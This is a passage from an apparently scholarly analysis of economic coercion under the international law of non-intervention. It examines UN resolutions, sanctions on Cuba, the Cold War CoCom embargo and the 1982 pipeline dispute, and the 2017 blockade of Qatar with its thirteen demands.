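In 1965 the Assembly adopted its first declaration against intervention by 109 votes to none, with only the United Kingdom abstaining. The declaration forbade economic measures to coerce a state in order to subordinate its sovereign rights or to secure advantages from it. The Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 changed that "or" to "and", which narrowed the prohibition to measures with both aims.

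In negotiating the 1970 text, many developing and Soviet-bloc governments wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure, but Western governments refused. The compromise kept economic coercion out of the section on force and put it in the preamble and the section on non-intervention. The placement mattered because breaching the ban on force has more serious consequences, and because governments could not agree how to distinguish unlawful pressure from hard bargaining.

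Much the same thing happened at the Vienna conference on the law of treaties in 1969. Nineteen states proposed that economic or political pressure to sign a treaty should make it void, as an unlawful threat of force does. Western delegations feared that governments would use such a rule to escape treaties they regretted. The sponsors dropped the amendment in return for a separate declaration that condemned economic coercion but did not make the resulting treaties void.

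The last of these votes came in December 1974, when the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Article 32 repeats the ban on using economic measures to coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. The United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and three other Western European states voted against the Charter, but they objected mainly to the article on nationalised property, so their votes are poor evidence that they rejected Article 32.

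By then the Arab oil embargo had reversed the sides in the argument. The American lawyers Jordan Paust and Albert Blaustein argued in 1974 that the producers had broken the ban on economic coercion. Ibrahim Shihata, a lawyer who worked for a Kuwaiti development fund, defended the producers' freedom to choose their customers. Governments and their lawyers have tended to find the ban clearer when their own country was the target.

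None of these texts defines "coerce". Developing states got a rule that names economic measures, but it was vague enough that Western states could keep using sanctions without admitting a breach.

### Whether custom now forbids unilateral sanctions

Since then the Assembly has passed two further series of resolutions on unilateral sanctions in general. One deals with economic measures as a means of coercion against developing countries, and developed states have mostly abstained on it. The other, on human rights and unilateral coercive measures, has drawn about fifty votes against, mostly from developed states.

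Hofer (2017), in *The Developed/Developing Divide on Unilateral Coercive Measures*, concluded that these resolutions do not establish a new rule of customary international law, for two reasons. First, a typical resolution urges states to stop adopting unilateral measures "not in accordance with international law", and any government can accept that wording and still believe that its own sanctions comply. Second, developed and developing states are divided, so there is no general agreement on the law.

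The International Court of Justice used similar reasoning in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal, but the Court held that resolutions adopted with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions did not establish *opinio juris*. The general resolutions on sanctions have the same weakness. The Cuban resolutions had near-unanimous support for years, but they are much less clear about which rule the embargo breaks.

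Idriss Jazairy, who became the first UN Special Rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures in 2015, was more sympathetic to the claim. In a report that year he asked whether so many resolutions might signal an emerging rule of customary law, or even a rule from which no state may depart. He defined unilateral coercive measures as covering pressure on a state's exercise of its sovereign rights that aims at "some specific change" in its policy, which is close to the demand test. His successor, Alena Douhan, argues that a unilateral sanction is lawful only if it breaks no obligation or qualifies as a countermeasure, and that many current sanctions meet neither condition. Her test is ordinary law, but whether many sanctions fail it depends on what counts as intervention and on the facts of each case.

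Rebecca Barber, who reviewed the Assembly's record in a 2021 article, reads the resolutions more narrowly. The Assembly has condemned unilateral sanctions dozens of times, but it has also urged states to impose sanctions without a binding Security Council decision, notably on South Africa under apartheid. These positions are consistent if the Assembly objects only to sanctions that are unlawful on other grounds, such as those that coerce a state on matters it is free to decide. On this reading, the words "not in accordance with international law" limit which sanctions the resolutions condemn, but the resolutions add little to the rule of 1970.

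According to Hofer, Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont noted in a 2012 survey of the law, written about European sanctions on Iran, that lawyers often give embargoes as examples of retorsion, while developing states argue in the General Assembly that unilateral sanctions are unlawful coercion.

The strongest argument for a prohibition is the number of states that support it. Most of the world's governments have condemned unilateral sanctions for decades, and a rule of customary law does not need unanimous support. In 2016 China and Russia jointly declared that the recognised rules of international law do not allow states to impose their will on others through such sanctions. Supporters can also point out that in 1986 the International Court of Justice upheld the rule against backing rebels even though states often broke it.

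The comparison fails because the governments that armed rebels did not call their conduct lawful, while the United States, the European Union and others do call their sanctions lawful. The extensive use of these sanctions is therefore evidence against a prohibition. If a prohibition did emerge, the states imposing them could claim exemption as persistent objectors. States on the other side have also been inconsistent, since Arab producers used oil as a weapon and African states campaigned for sanctions on South Africa.

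The evidence does not support a general ban on unilateral sanctions. Sanctions can still breach the existing non-intervention rule, though governments that use them sometimes treat the lack of a general ban as settling the matter. Western states accepted the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, which names economic measures in its statement of that rule. Cuba does not need a new rule against sanctions if it can show that the embargo is coercive under the existing one. The General Assembly votes cannot settle whether it is, because states have never agreed on how much pressure is coercive.

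### Secondary sanctions and the rights of third countries

Secondary sanctions penalize people or companies in third countries for dealing with the target. They raise a different legal question, namely whether the United States may control what a Canadian or Spanish company does in Cuba.

The 1992 Act barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from trading with Cuba and kept ships that had called there out of American ports for 180 days. Helms-Burton went further by letting Americans sue foreign companies that profit from property Cuba confiscated and by barring those companies' executives from entering the United States. The European Union responded in 1996 with a regulation that forbids European companies to comply. It also began a case at the World Trade Organization but suspended it in 1997 after a settlement with Washington.

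The White House's order of 1 May, *Imposing Sanctions on Those Responsible for Repression in Cuba* (2026), applies to far more foreigners. It allows the United States to freeze the American assets of any foreign person who works in Cuba's energy, defence, mining, financial or security sectors. A foreign bank that handles a significant transaction for someone sanctioned under the order can lose its accounts at American banks, which it needs for payments in dollars. Squire Patton Boggs' *The 1 May 2026 Executive Order on Cuba* calls this an unprecedented expansion, because earlier sanctions on Cuba did not authorise such penalties on foreigners for dealing with the island. Latinvex's *US Tightens Cuba Sanctions* (2026) reports that the Canadian miner Sherritt soon halted its joint venture there.

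The United States argues that the order operates on American territory, where it may decide who uses its banks and who enters the country, and that foreign companies remain free to choose Cuba instead. This is a respectable argument for refusing new business, which is a form of withholding. It is weaker for freezing assets that a company already owns, and weaker still for lawsuits over what foreigners did in Cuba. A state generally needs a recognised connection to foreigners' conduct abroad to regulate it, such as a direct effect on its own territory or a threat to its security, and a mine in Cuba has no obvious connection of that kind to the United States.

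Third countries may also have their own intervention claims. Mexico is ordinarily free to decide whom it sells oil to, and the January order threatened Mexico's exports unless it decided as Washington wished. UN human rights experts made both claims in a statement reproduced in Scoop's *UN Experts Condemn US Executive Order Imposing Fuel Blockade On Cuba* (2026), accusing the United States of coercing Cuba and of compelling other states to change their lawful commercial relations. The two claims need separate proof, because Mexico could have been coerced even if Cuba had found another supplier the next day.

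This distinction also explains why many member states of the European Union can vote against the Cuban embargo while the Union imposes sanctions of its own. They object to penalties on third parties much more than to a state's refusal to trade, so their votes do not amount to support for a ban on unilateral sanctions.

### Human rights limits

Under human rights law, an embargo that foreseeably deprives people of medical care or clean water may be unlawful even if its purpose is lawful, such as stopping arms shipments. A human rights argument against the embargo therefore does not require proof of a United States demand on Cuba, a reserved domain or a loss of control.

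In May 2026 UN experts described Cuba's situation as "energy starvation", in which the lack of fuel cripples essential services. Cuba's foreign minister told the Assembly in July that infant mortality had risen from 4 deaths per 1,000 births in 2025 to 9.9. The United States disputes the cause. MarineLink's *US Sanctions Cuban State Oil Company* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio accusing the Cuban government of hoarding fuel for its security forces and empty tourist hotels. Both accounts could be partly true, and Cuba's misuse of fuel would not release the United States from responsibility for any part it played in the shortage.

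The legal difficulty is showing that the United States owes human rights duties to people in Cuba. It has signed but never ratified the main treaty on economic and social rights, which covers health and food. It has ratified the treaty on civil and political rights, which protects the right to life, but maintains that its duties under that treaty apply only within its own territory. The UN committee on economic and social rights took a broader view in 1997, writing that those who impose sanctions must take those rights fully into account and respond to disproportionate suffering among vulnerable groups. Its comments are influential but do not bind states.

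Human rights constrain a state more firmly when it relies on countermeasures. If the United States admitted that the oil cut-off broke an obligation but defended it as a countermeasure against Cuban wrongdoing, the defence would fail to the extent that the measures affected fundamental human rights. Just Security adds that most of the American complaints, such as Cuba's hosting of foreign intelligence posts, do not concern breaches of obligations owed to the United States.

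Cuba and its supporters use some terms that go beyond what the evidence supports. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and aiming to change the government does not meet that requirement. "Collective punishment" is a term from the law of armed conflict, and Just Security finds no armed conflict between the two countries.

The two objections also have different remedies. The United States could largely meet the human rights objection by letting in enough fuel for hospitals, water pumps and power stations, as it did when it allowed a Russian tanker to dock in March 2026. That would not change the conditions in Helms-Burton, on which the intervention argument is based.

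## The Cold War technology embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1994, Western governments refused to sell advanced technology to the Soviet bloc because they wanted its armed forces to stay behind their own. American law lists what Cuba must do to end the embargo against it, but Western governments set no such conditions for the Soviet bloc, and no single concession would have changed their aim. The technology embargo could therefore count as intervention only if intervention does not require a demand.

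### How CoCom worked

Western governments ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg began its work in January 1950. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that the members may never have put in writing. There was no treaty, and members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions. During the secret talks that led to the embargo, several European governments doubted that it was lawful.

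CoCom kept one list for weapons, another for nuclear materials and reactors, and a third for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial goods to communist countries without CoCom's consent. They could sell some other goods in limited quantities, and others if they monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from an estimated 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to about 150 by the 1970s.

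A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could ask CoCom for an exception. Representatives met weekly in Paris, and every member had to agree, which they nearly always did. CoCom turned down 12 of the 1,380 requests it considered in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Companies probably did not apply for sales that had no chance, so these figures make CoCom look more lenient than it was.

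Computers made up between 52 and 66 per cent of the value of approved exceptions from 1974 to 1977. The United States was the strictest member, yet it filed about half of all requests, probably because its companies led the world in computers. American officials judged a proposed sale by the machine's specifications, by who would use it and for what, and by whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

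Soviet bloc buyers could sometimes find another supplier. Sweden and Switzerland did not belong to CoCom, the committee that coordinated the embargo, though they co-operated informally, and CoCom's members did not always agree with one another. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French company got the contract.

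The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of American export controls, traces the embargo to NATO's military strategy. The alliance could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional weapons, so it relied on better technology as a "force multiplier". That strategy required controls on civilian goods that also had military uses.

The Soviet Union had little basis for challenging CoCom under trade law, because it did not belong to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Czechoslovakia did belong, and in 1949 it complained that American export licensing discriminated against it. The other parties rejected the complaint, which concerned trade rules rather than intervention.

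### The ban on pipeline equipment

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Congressional Research Service (1982) summarised the resulting dispute among allies. The Reagan administration argued that the pipeline would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and expose Europe to threats to cut off the gas. European governments replied that they could arrange other supplies for an emergency, and that Soviet gas would make them less dependent on OPEC oil.

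In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law and outlawed the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan blamed Moscow and, in a statement of 29 December (Reagan Library, 1981), suspended licences to export computers, electronics and other high technology to the Soviet Union. He also required licences for a longer list of oil and gas equipment and stopped issuing those licences. Controls from 1978 had already covered equipment for finding and extracting oil and gas, and the new ones added equipment for transporting them, including the turbines that drive gas through a pipeline.

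Companies in Britain, West Germany and Italy had contracts to supply these turbines, using designs and rotors from the American company General Electric. They could no longer get the rotors from the United States, but a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make them under a General Electric licence. In a statement on 18 June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to equipment that foreign companies made under American licences (Reagan Library, 1982). The ban therefore also covered Alsthom-Atlantique's rotors.

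The extension applied to subsidiaries' products even if they contained nothing American. It also covered products based on technology that American companies had licensed years before any such ban existed. An October brief from the Congressional Research Service (1982) valued the contract of one turbine maker, AEG-Kanis, at $265 million and warned that its parent company might go bankrupt without the contract.

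### The European protest

On 12 August the European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, sent Washington a legal protest. It argued that the June rules exceeded American jurisdiction, meaning the authority to make rules for people and companies. A state may generally regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its own nationals abroad. The Community argued that a company registered and operating in France met neither condition, whoever owned its shares. It added that "goods and technology do not have any nationality," so using an American design did not make a French rotor American.

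The Community rejected two more disputed grounds for regulating foreigners abroad, arguing that the United States had not based the rules on its national security and that European sales to the Soviet Union had no direct and substantial effect on American territory. The Community also pointed out that American law itself protected American companies from foreign boycotts.

Britain objected on the same ground. Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, told the House of Lords on 2 August that the embargo extended American jurisdiction in a way "repugnant in international law" (Hansard, 1982). In September a Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union, holding that the United States had no jurisdiction to forbid it.

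The American government's own lawyers largely agreed with the Europeans. Reagan Library's *Sanctions*, a folder of declassified papers, contains two legal assessments from August 1982. They distinguish sharply between the parts of the embargo:

| What the United States banned | Since | Its lawyers' view under international law |
|---|---|---|
| Exports from the United States | 1978, widened in 1981 | Defensible |
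| Re-export of American goods from other countries | 1978, widened in 1981 | Controversial but defensible |
| Foreign subsidiaries' sales of goods with no American content | June 1982 | Arguable, but "not free from doubt" |
| Foreign companies' sales of goods based on American technology, even if they had obtained it before any such ban | June 1982 | No apparent support |

The lawyers defended control over re-exports by arguing that a state that may refuse a sale may also attach conditions to it, and that those conditions may still apply once the goods are abroad. But Washington had set no such condition when General Electric sent its technology to Alsthom, and was adding one afterwards.

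### Whether anyone pleaded non-intervention

None of these legal texts relies on the non-intervention rule. The European Community came closest when it twice called the June rules an "unacceptable interference", once in its affairs and once in its commercial policy, and invoked each state's right to organise its own economy. But it attributed the interference to the United States exceeding its jurisdiction, and did not argue that anyone had coerced a European government. A British MP asked about American efforts "to coerce European companies" while the United States itself sold the Soviet Union grain (Hansard (1982)). However, the non-intervention rule protects states, so pressure on companies counts only if it is a way of coercing their governments.

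The Europeans probably left intervention out for two reasons. A complaint about jurisdiction was easier to win because they did not have to show coercion. Western governments had also spent much of the previous two decades resisting broad bans on economic pressure, and most of those protesting belonged to CoCom. A broad claim about economic intervention could have been used against their own embargo.

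Soviet complaints were mostly political. In *Russia's economic lifeline*, Nahaylo (1982) described Moscow's response to the pipeline ban as a crude mixture of "bluff and threats". In November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Tikhonov, blamed American sanctions and embargoes for the decline in trade, according to the newspaper report *Super-Powers show willing to crack ice* (Papers Past).

The Soviet Union would have had difficulty claiming intervention, because Reagan tied the sanctions to its pressure on Poland, including military manoeuvres. It had no right to threaten its neighbour with force, so pressure to stop such threats would not have intruded on its reserved domain. But Reagan also wanted national reconciliation in Poland, and cited the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding political agreement. To that extent, the Soviet Union could have argued that he was pressing it on matters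 of policy.

Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982, while Poland was still under martial law. In a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), he said they were no longer needed because the allies had agreed to stronger measures, including signing no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives and tightening controls on strategic goods. France promptly denied being a party to the agreement. Four days before the address, according to minutes held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Secretary of State George Shultz had told the National Security Council that the common ground with the allies let them feel they had not negotiated "under duress".

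### Coercion without a demand

Milanovic developed the control test to explain cases that do not fit the demand test. A government that secretly changes the vote count in a neighbour's election demands nothing and threatens nobody, yet the neighbour's voters lose control of who governs them. Support for rebels is an older example. The 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration forbids it whether or not the supporting state wants a particular concession.

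An intervention can be unlawful even if the target does not know about it. A government that discovers a hacked vote count can hold the election again, so the hack does the most damage if nobody finds it. It would make little sense to call the hack lawful until someone discovered it. A target that has received a demand, by contrast, always knows about it.

The requirement of intent is more contentious. Milanovic imagines a state planting malware in another's military computers, which accidentally spreads to the election commission and disrupts a vote. The target has lost some control, but the attacker did not mean to affect the election. Milanovic considers the law unsettled on whether intent is always necessary, but sees good reasons to require it. Without that requirement, a country whose factory smoke drifted over the border and forced a neighbour to protect its population might be guilty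 of intervention. The relevant intent is to take away control, whatever the motive, so a state that rigs an election to keep out a tyrant still has that intent.

Milanovic would also count some failed attempts as intervention, such as when a state pays generals to overthrow a foreign government but the police arrest them before they can do so.

The control test requires the act itself to affect a matter that the target is entitled to control. Lost sugar income would therefore count as coercion only if it deprived the government of control over a policy. The demand test, by contrast, can be met by using one thing as leverage over another, such as sugar purchases over foreign policy.

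The loss must also be fairly serious, so hacking a single voting machine would not be enough. The threshold is unclear, and Milanovic leaves open whether American limits on chip exports to China would meet it.

### How governments define coercion in cyberspace

Much of the evidence that states accept a control test comes from their statements on cyber operations. The CCDCOE sorts these statements into two approaches, one based on compelling the target to change its behaviour, which resembles the demand test, and one based on loss of control. It adds that coercion requires intent under both approaches, and that persuasion or propaganda alone does not amount to coercion.

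New Zealand gave one of the clearest versions of the control test in 2020, when it defined coercion as "an intention to deprive the target state of control" over inherently sovereign functions. It added that one may sometimes infer the intention from the effects. Australia refers to depriving a state of the ability to "control, decide upon or govern" such matters, and gives the stability of a country's financial system as an example. In 2022 the United Kingdom's attorney general also defined coercion by loss of control, and was willing to treat disruptive cyber operations as coercive even if they did not force the target to take a particular action.

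Denmark is closer to the other approach. It stated in 2023 that an act may be coercive if it could compel a state to do something it would not otherwise do. But it also requires that the act be designed to have "a decisive impact on outcomes or conduct", and a hacked vote count can decide an outcome without changing anyone's conduct. Germany combined the two ideas in 2021, defining coercion as an act by which a state's internal processes are "significantly influenced or thwarted" and its will is "manifestly bent". A strict reading of the second condition would exclude an undetected hack, since nobody's will has bent. Yet Germany accepts that disabling election technology may be intervention.

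These statements are good evidence that a state can coerce another without making a demand, but much weaker evidence about trade. Their examples are mostly hacked elections and disinformation. Australia, Britain, Denmark and Germany also all belonged to CoCom, so probably none of them meant to adopt a definition that would condemn refusals to sell technology. Milanovic argues that the rule must mean the same thing for cyber operations as for everything else, which seems right. But Germany judges cyber operations by comparing them with coercion outside cyberspace, so its statement depends on an answer about economic pressure that it does not give.

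### Whether a refusal to sell can take away control

Taken literally, the control test could make an ordinary refusal to sell unlawful. A country that wants a computer industry but cannot buy the machines to start one is less able to carry out its choice. The same is true of a country that wants an air force but cannot find anyone to sell it aircraft. Yet governments routinely refuse arms sales, and hardly anyone calls that intervention.

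This difficulty can be resolved by asking what the target could have done if the other state had left it alone. Without General Electric's rotors, the Soviet Union was no worse off than if the company had never made any. A government is worse off, however, when another state hacks its election or stops it from buying from a willing third country. This is why the difference between withholding and depriving matters to the control test.

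For this purpose, it is reasonable to treat goods in a country as that country's to withhold, even if a private company owns them. One objection is that Washington was not refusing to supply anything of its own when it blocked the sale, because the rotors belonged to General Electric, which was willing to sell them. But governments ordinarily decide what may leave their territory, and even the European Community's protest rested on each state's authority over its own territory.

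By this reasoning, the December 1981 ban on exports from the United States was withholding. The control of re-exports was arguably withholding too, if the foreign buyer had accepted the condition when it bought the goods. The June 1982 rules were depriving, because they tried to stop European companies from selling European turbines that the Soviet Union could otherwise have bought. The American lawyers found this part of the embargo the hardest to defend.

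A ban on turbine exports can harm a state by delaying its pipeline and raising the cost, but a government that can still build the pipeline keeps control over its energy policy. The European Community argued that Soviet factories could finish the pipeline, and that existing pipelines had enough spare capacity to start deliveries on time. It also expected the ban to push the Soviet Union into making better turbines of its own.

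The European governments had a somewhat better claim than the Soviet Union under the control test. France has the right to decide whether French companies may export turbines, and Washington was trying to make that decision for it. The attempt largely failed because France ordered Alsthom to ship and Britain told its companies to honour their contracts.

CoCom is harder to classify. Each member withheld only its own goods, but together they closed off much of the market. The 1970 Declaration applies to groups of states as well as single ones. If every member joined freely, it is difficult to see how their lawful refusals deprived the Soviet Union of anything that had been on offer. But if some joined under pressure, the state that pressured them was blocking sales they wanted to make.

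The United States put some pressure on Western Europe early on. In 1949 American aid to the region came to nearly $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, and in the later Battle Act the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. It never carried out the threat. In 1979, long after the aid had dwindled, West German officials still told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom was necessary. CoCom in its later decades therefore looks much more like joint withholding than like depriving.

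A refusal to supply goods is easiest to treat as a loss of control when the target state depends on the supplier. Suppose a country runs its power stations on turbines that only one foreign company can repair, and that company's government bans the sale of spare parts in order to shut the stations down. The ban disables machines that the country already owns. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found no intervention when the United States ended aid on which Nicaragua had relied, but Nicaragua had lost income, not the use of something it owned.

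## The 2017 blockade of Qatar and its thirteen demands

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut their links with Qatar, a small and very rich gas exporter, and 18 days later sent it thirteen written demands. Western governments, by contrast, never told the Soviet Union what it would have to do to buy their computers. The Qatar case fits the demand test closely, but it is still hard because some of the four states' measures, such as breaking off diplomatic relations, would ordinarily be retorsion.

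### Closed borders and a ten-day deadline

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had quarrelled with Qatar for years. The crisis began on 24 May 2017, when Qatari media published remarks attributed to Qatar's emir that criticised American hostility to Iran. Qatar said hackers had planted them, but the four states rejected that explanation.

On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties with Qatar and gave Qatari diplomats 48 hours to leave. According to OHCHR (2017), the UN human rights office, the three Gulf states also closed all air, sea and land links, gave Qataris 14 days to leave and ordered their own citizens home. Egypt closed its airspace to Qatari aircraft but did not formally expel Qataris.

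Qatar's only land border is with Saudi Arabia, and about 800 trucks a day crossed it before the blockade. Few of Qatar's imports came from its Gulf neighbours, but most of its trade, including much of its food and medicine, passed through Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. People rushed to supermarkets to stock up. Imports in June were about 40 per cent lower than a year earlier. The government put tens of billions of dollars into the economy as foreign deposits left Qatari banks. Qatar Airways had only a narrow corridor to the north, through Iranian airspace.

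The measures also divided families. *Visit to Qatar* (Douhan, 2021) reported that almost 3,000 Qataris returned abruptly from the three Gulf states, leaving relatives, jobs and property behind. Official data showed 6,474 marriages between Qataris and citizens of those states. Governments threatened citizens who stayed in Qatar with the loss of their nationality, though OHCHR learned of no case in which they had carried out the threat. The four states later made exceptions for some families and students.

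The measures against Qatar were a "blockade" only in a loose sense. In law, a blockade stops ships on their way to another country's ports, and the four states closed only their own territory and airspace. Much of what they did was therefore withholding access to what they controlled. But when Saudi Arabia stopped trucks bringing goods from Jordan and Lebanon, it cut Qatar off from willing sellers in other countries.

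Kuwait, the mediator, delivered the demands on 23 June, and Qatar had ten days to accept them. The German broadcaster DW reported that the list was leaked and not officially published. *Ultimatum to Qatar* (2017), a commentary on the Arab politics website Al-Bab, includes a summary translated by the Associated Press. Qatar was to close the broadcaster Al Jazeera, shut a Turkish military base, reduce its relations with Iran, pay compensation and accept twelve years of compliance checks.

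Qatar refused, calling the demands blatant violations of its sovereignty and of the principle of non-intervention. On 5 July the four states replaced the list with six broader principles, which, according to OHCHR, still included closing Al Jazeera and the Turkish base. Douhan, however, reports that Kuwait delivered the list and the principles together on 23 June. The dispute ended on 5 January 2021 with a declaration at a Gulf summit in Al-Ula, Saudi Arabia. The full terms remain confidential, so Qatar may have conceded something in private, but Al Jazeera stayed on the air and the Turkish troops remained in Qatar.

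### Demand, threat and harm

Under Milanovic's extortion model, the demand test, the coercing state demands something within the target's reserved domain and threatens harm if the target refuses. If the target does refuse, the coercing state might then inflict the harm to make it change its mind. Stopping trucks at a border can impose heavy economic losses on a state for keeping a television station, even though it does not interfere with the station itself.

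The four states took these steps in a different order. *Qatar row*, a news report from that June, described the demands as conditions for lifting sanctions that had already been in force for more than two weeks. The list contained no threat of a penalty for refusal and would lapse after ten days. The order makes little difference to the test, because harm that will continue until a government gives in influences its decision much as a threat of new harm does. It matters more for the first 18 days, when the four states had accused Qatar of supporting terrorism but had not yet issued their demands. A court assessing that period would have had to infer a demand from the accusations.

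To coerce another state, a state must intend its pressure to change what the target does, but it need not intend to carry out its threat. Milanovic imagines that Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border in 2021 as a bluff and Ukraine gave in. Ukraine would still have been coerced, because it could reasonably believe the threat.

An ultimatum written to be refused is harder to classify, because a government that wants only a refusal is not trying to change the target's decision. Al-Bab saw no realistic prospect that Qatar would accept terms that would effectively end its independence, and thought the list had more to do with escalating the confrontation than with reaching an agreement. However, the four states kept up their measures for three and a half years and offered Qatar revised terms, which suggests that they did want concessions.

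Milanovic distinguishes four variants of this kind of coercion, according to whether the coercing state goes beyond threats and whether the target complies:

| | The target refuses | The target complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat only** | Failed coercion by threat | Successful coercion by threat |
| **Harm inflicted** | Failed coercion despite harm, as with Qatar and Cuba | Successful coercion by harm |

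He would count all four as coercion. In his view, the wrong is putting improper pressure on a choice that a state is entitled to make freely, however the state responds. Inflicting harm is worse than threatening it, but the threat is enough. If only successful pressure counted, Qatar would lose its legal protection because it had the money to hold out.

Another objection to requiring success is that it is difficult to prove. Helal (2019) points out in *On Coercion in International Law* that governments act from several motives at once, and that outsiders can rarely tell which one was decisive. North Korea's promise to denuclearise in 2018 may have been a response to sanctions or a move it had planned all along. Requiring success would also produce absurd results. Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in 1914 would not count as coercive, because Serbia did not accept it in full and a world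 war followed.

Those who favor a higher threshold can cite the International Law Commission, which wrote in 2001 that coercion must leave a state "no effective choice" but to comply. But the Commission was defining when a state that breaks the law under pressure can pass the responsibility to the state that applied the pressure. It makes sense to excuse a lawbreaker only if the pressure was almost irresistible. That doesn't make pressure lawful whenever a government could have resisted it.

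### Demands that Qatar had no right to refuse

Qatar may already have had legal duties on matters covered by some of the thirteen demands. Milanovic considers that most of the demands clearly fell within Qatar's reserved domain, but names three that might not have: that Qatar end its alleged interference in other states, end its alleged support for terrorist organisations, and pay for losses it had allegedly caused.

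| Demand | Was Qatar free to refuse? |
|---|---|
| Close Al Jazeera and other news outlets that Qatar funded | Yes |
| Close the Turkish base and reduce relations with Iran | Yes, though it had to obey UN sanctions |
| Align its policies with those of other Gulf and Arab countries | Yes, except where it had already promised to do so |
| End contact with the four states' political opponents and hand over its files on them | Yes |
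| Stop granting citizenship to their wanted nationals | Yes |
| Hand over people they wanted | Yes, unless a treaty required extradition |
| Cut ties with named groups and declare them terrorist | Not for al-Qaida and Islamic State, which are under UN sanctions, but yes for the Muslim Brotherhood and Hezbollah |
| Stop funding anyone the four states, the United States or others had designated as terrorist | Partly: it could not finance terrorism, but other governments' lists did not bind it |
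| End interference in other states' affairs | No, if the allegation was true |
| Pay compensation for deaths and financial losses | No, if its own breaches had caused them |
| Accept compliance checks for twelve years | Yes |

Milanovic argues that pressure to make a state obey the law cannot be intervention, however coercive, because breaking the law is not part of any state's reserved domain. No state may choose to finance terrorist attacks on its neighbours. His example is trade restrictions meant to make Russia end its invasion of Ukraine. Some are probably coercive, but Russia has no right to decide freely whether to invade.

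Qatar's earlier promises make some of the demands harder to classify. The four states told Douhan that Qatar had broken agreements Gulf governments made in Riyadh in 2013 and 2014. Those texts, which became public in July 2017, included promises not to support the Muslim Brotherhood or hostile media. A demand that Al Jazeera stop campaigning against a neighbour's government might therefore have enforced a promise. But the four states demanded that Qatar close the whole network, which went well beyond what it had promised. The UN expert on freedom of expression was among those who condemned that demand.

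One objection to Milanovic's argument is that it lets powerful states decide for themselves who has broken the law and punish them. A government could accuse a rival of breaking a rule, ruin the rival's economy and deny that it had intervened, all without meeting the conditions for countermeasures, including proportionality. Qatar denied financing terrorism, and no independent body had determined whether the accusation was true.

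Milanovic concedes that his view allows some unilateral enforcement, but replies that self-help is unavoidable in a legal system with no central police. A state that takes countermeasures already acts at its own risk if it has misjudged the law, and he would apply the same principle to coercion. If the supposed duty does not exist, or leaves the target some discretion, the pressure may be unlawful intervention. Other rules still apply, so if the pressure breaks a trade treaty or violates human rights, the state must justify it as a countermeasure and meet all the conditions for one.

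This reply works for pressure that breaks some other rule, but not for retorsion. Suppose a country supplies most of its neighbour's food and has no trade treaty with it. The neighbour fails to pay a small debt owed under international law, and the country stops all food exports until it pays. On Milanovic's view, the export ban is not intervention, because the neighbour had no right to withhold the money. The ban also doesn't need to be justified as a countermeasure unless it breaches some other obligation. Human rights law might limit it, but states disagree about whether they owe human rights duties to people in other countries.

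The four states could not have used the argument for their list as a whole, because Milanovic requires the pressure to be strictly confined to enforcing legal duties. They used the border closures to press all thirteen demands, and did not offer to reopen the borders if Qatar met only the demands it was already legally bound to meet. If they had asked Qatar only to stop financing terrorism, they would have had a respectable defence to the charge of intervention.

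The blockading states also called their measures countermeasures. Breaking off diplomatic relations breached no obligation and so needed no such defence. For measures that did breach one, the defence faced several difficulties. Closing a Turkish base, as the states demanded, would not end any breach by Qatar unless Qatar had promised to close it. Egypt was not a party to the Riyadh agreements. Expelling people from their homes on 14 days' notice is hard to reconcile with the human rights limits on countermeasures.

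### Lawful acts and the problem of blackmail

Several of the measures against Qatar would have been lawful by themselves. Asking Qatar to close a television station was also lawful. The difficult question is whether combining the measures with the demand can make them unlawful, as it does in blackmail.

Milanovic gives the example of a union leader who threatens an employer with a strike unless it raises wages. This puts pressure on the employer, but most people think it justified. The same threat may be a crime if the leader demands a private bribe instead. The threat is identical in both cases, so the second is wrong because of how the threat connects to the demand.

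Criminal law limits which threats count as blackmail. English law punishes only an "unwarranted" demand with menaces, German law punishes a threat only if it is reprehensible in relation to its aim, and Canada exempts threats made with a reasonable justification or excuse. The ban on intervention has no such exception, because it applies "for any reason whatever". If states applied the reasoning behind blackmail law to intervention without these exceptions, they could hardly bargain at all. A government that offered to lift a tariff in return for a neighbour's vote at the United Nations might be breaking the law.

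A workable rule would have to forbid only some combinations of demand and pressure. Milanovic discusses three ways to draw the line. The first counts only force and support for rebels as coercion, so under it the four states did not coerce Qatar. The other two depend on the target's rights and on the severity of the harm.

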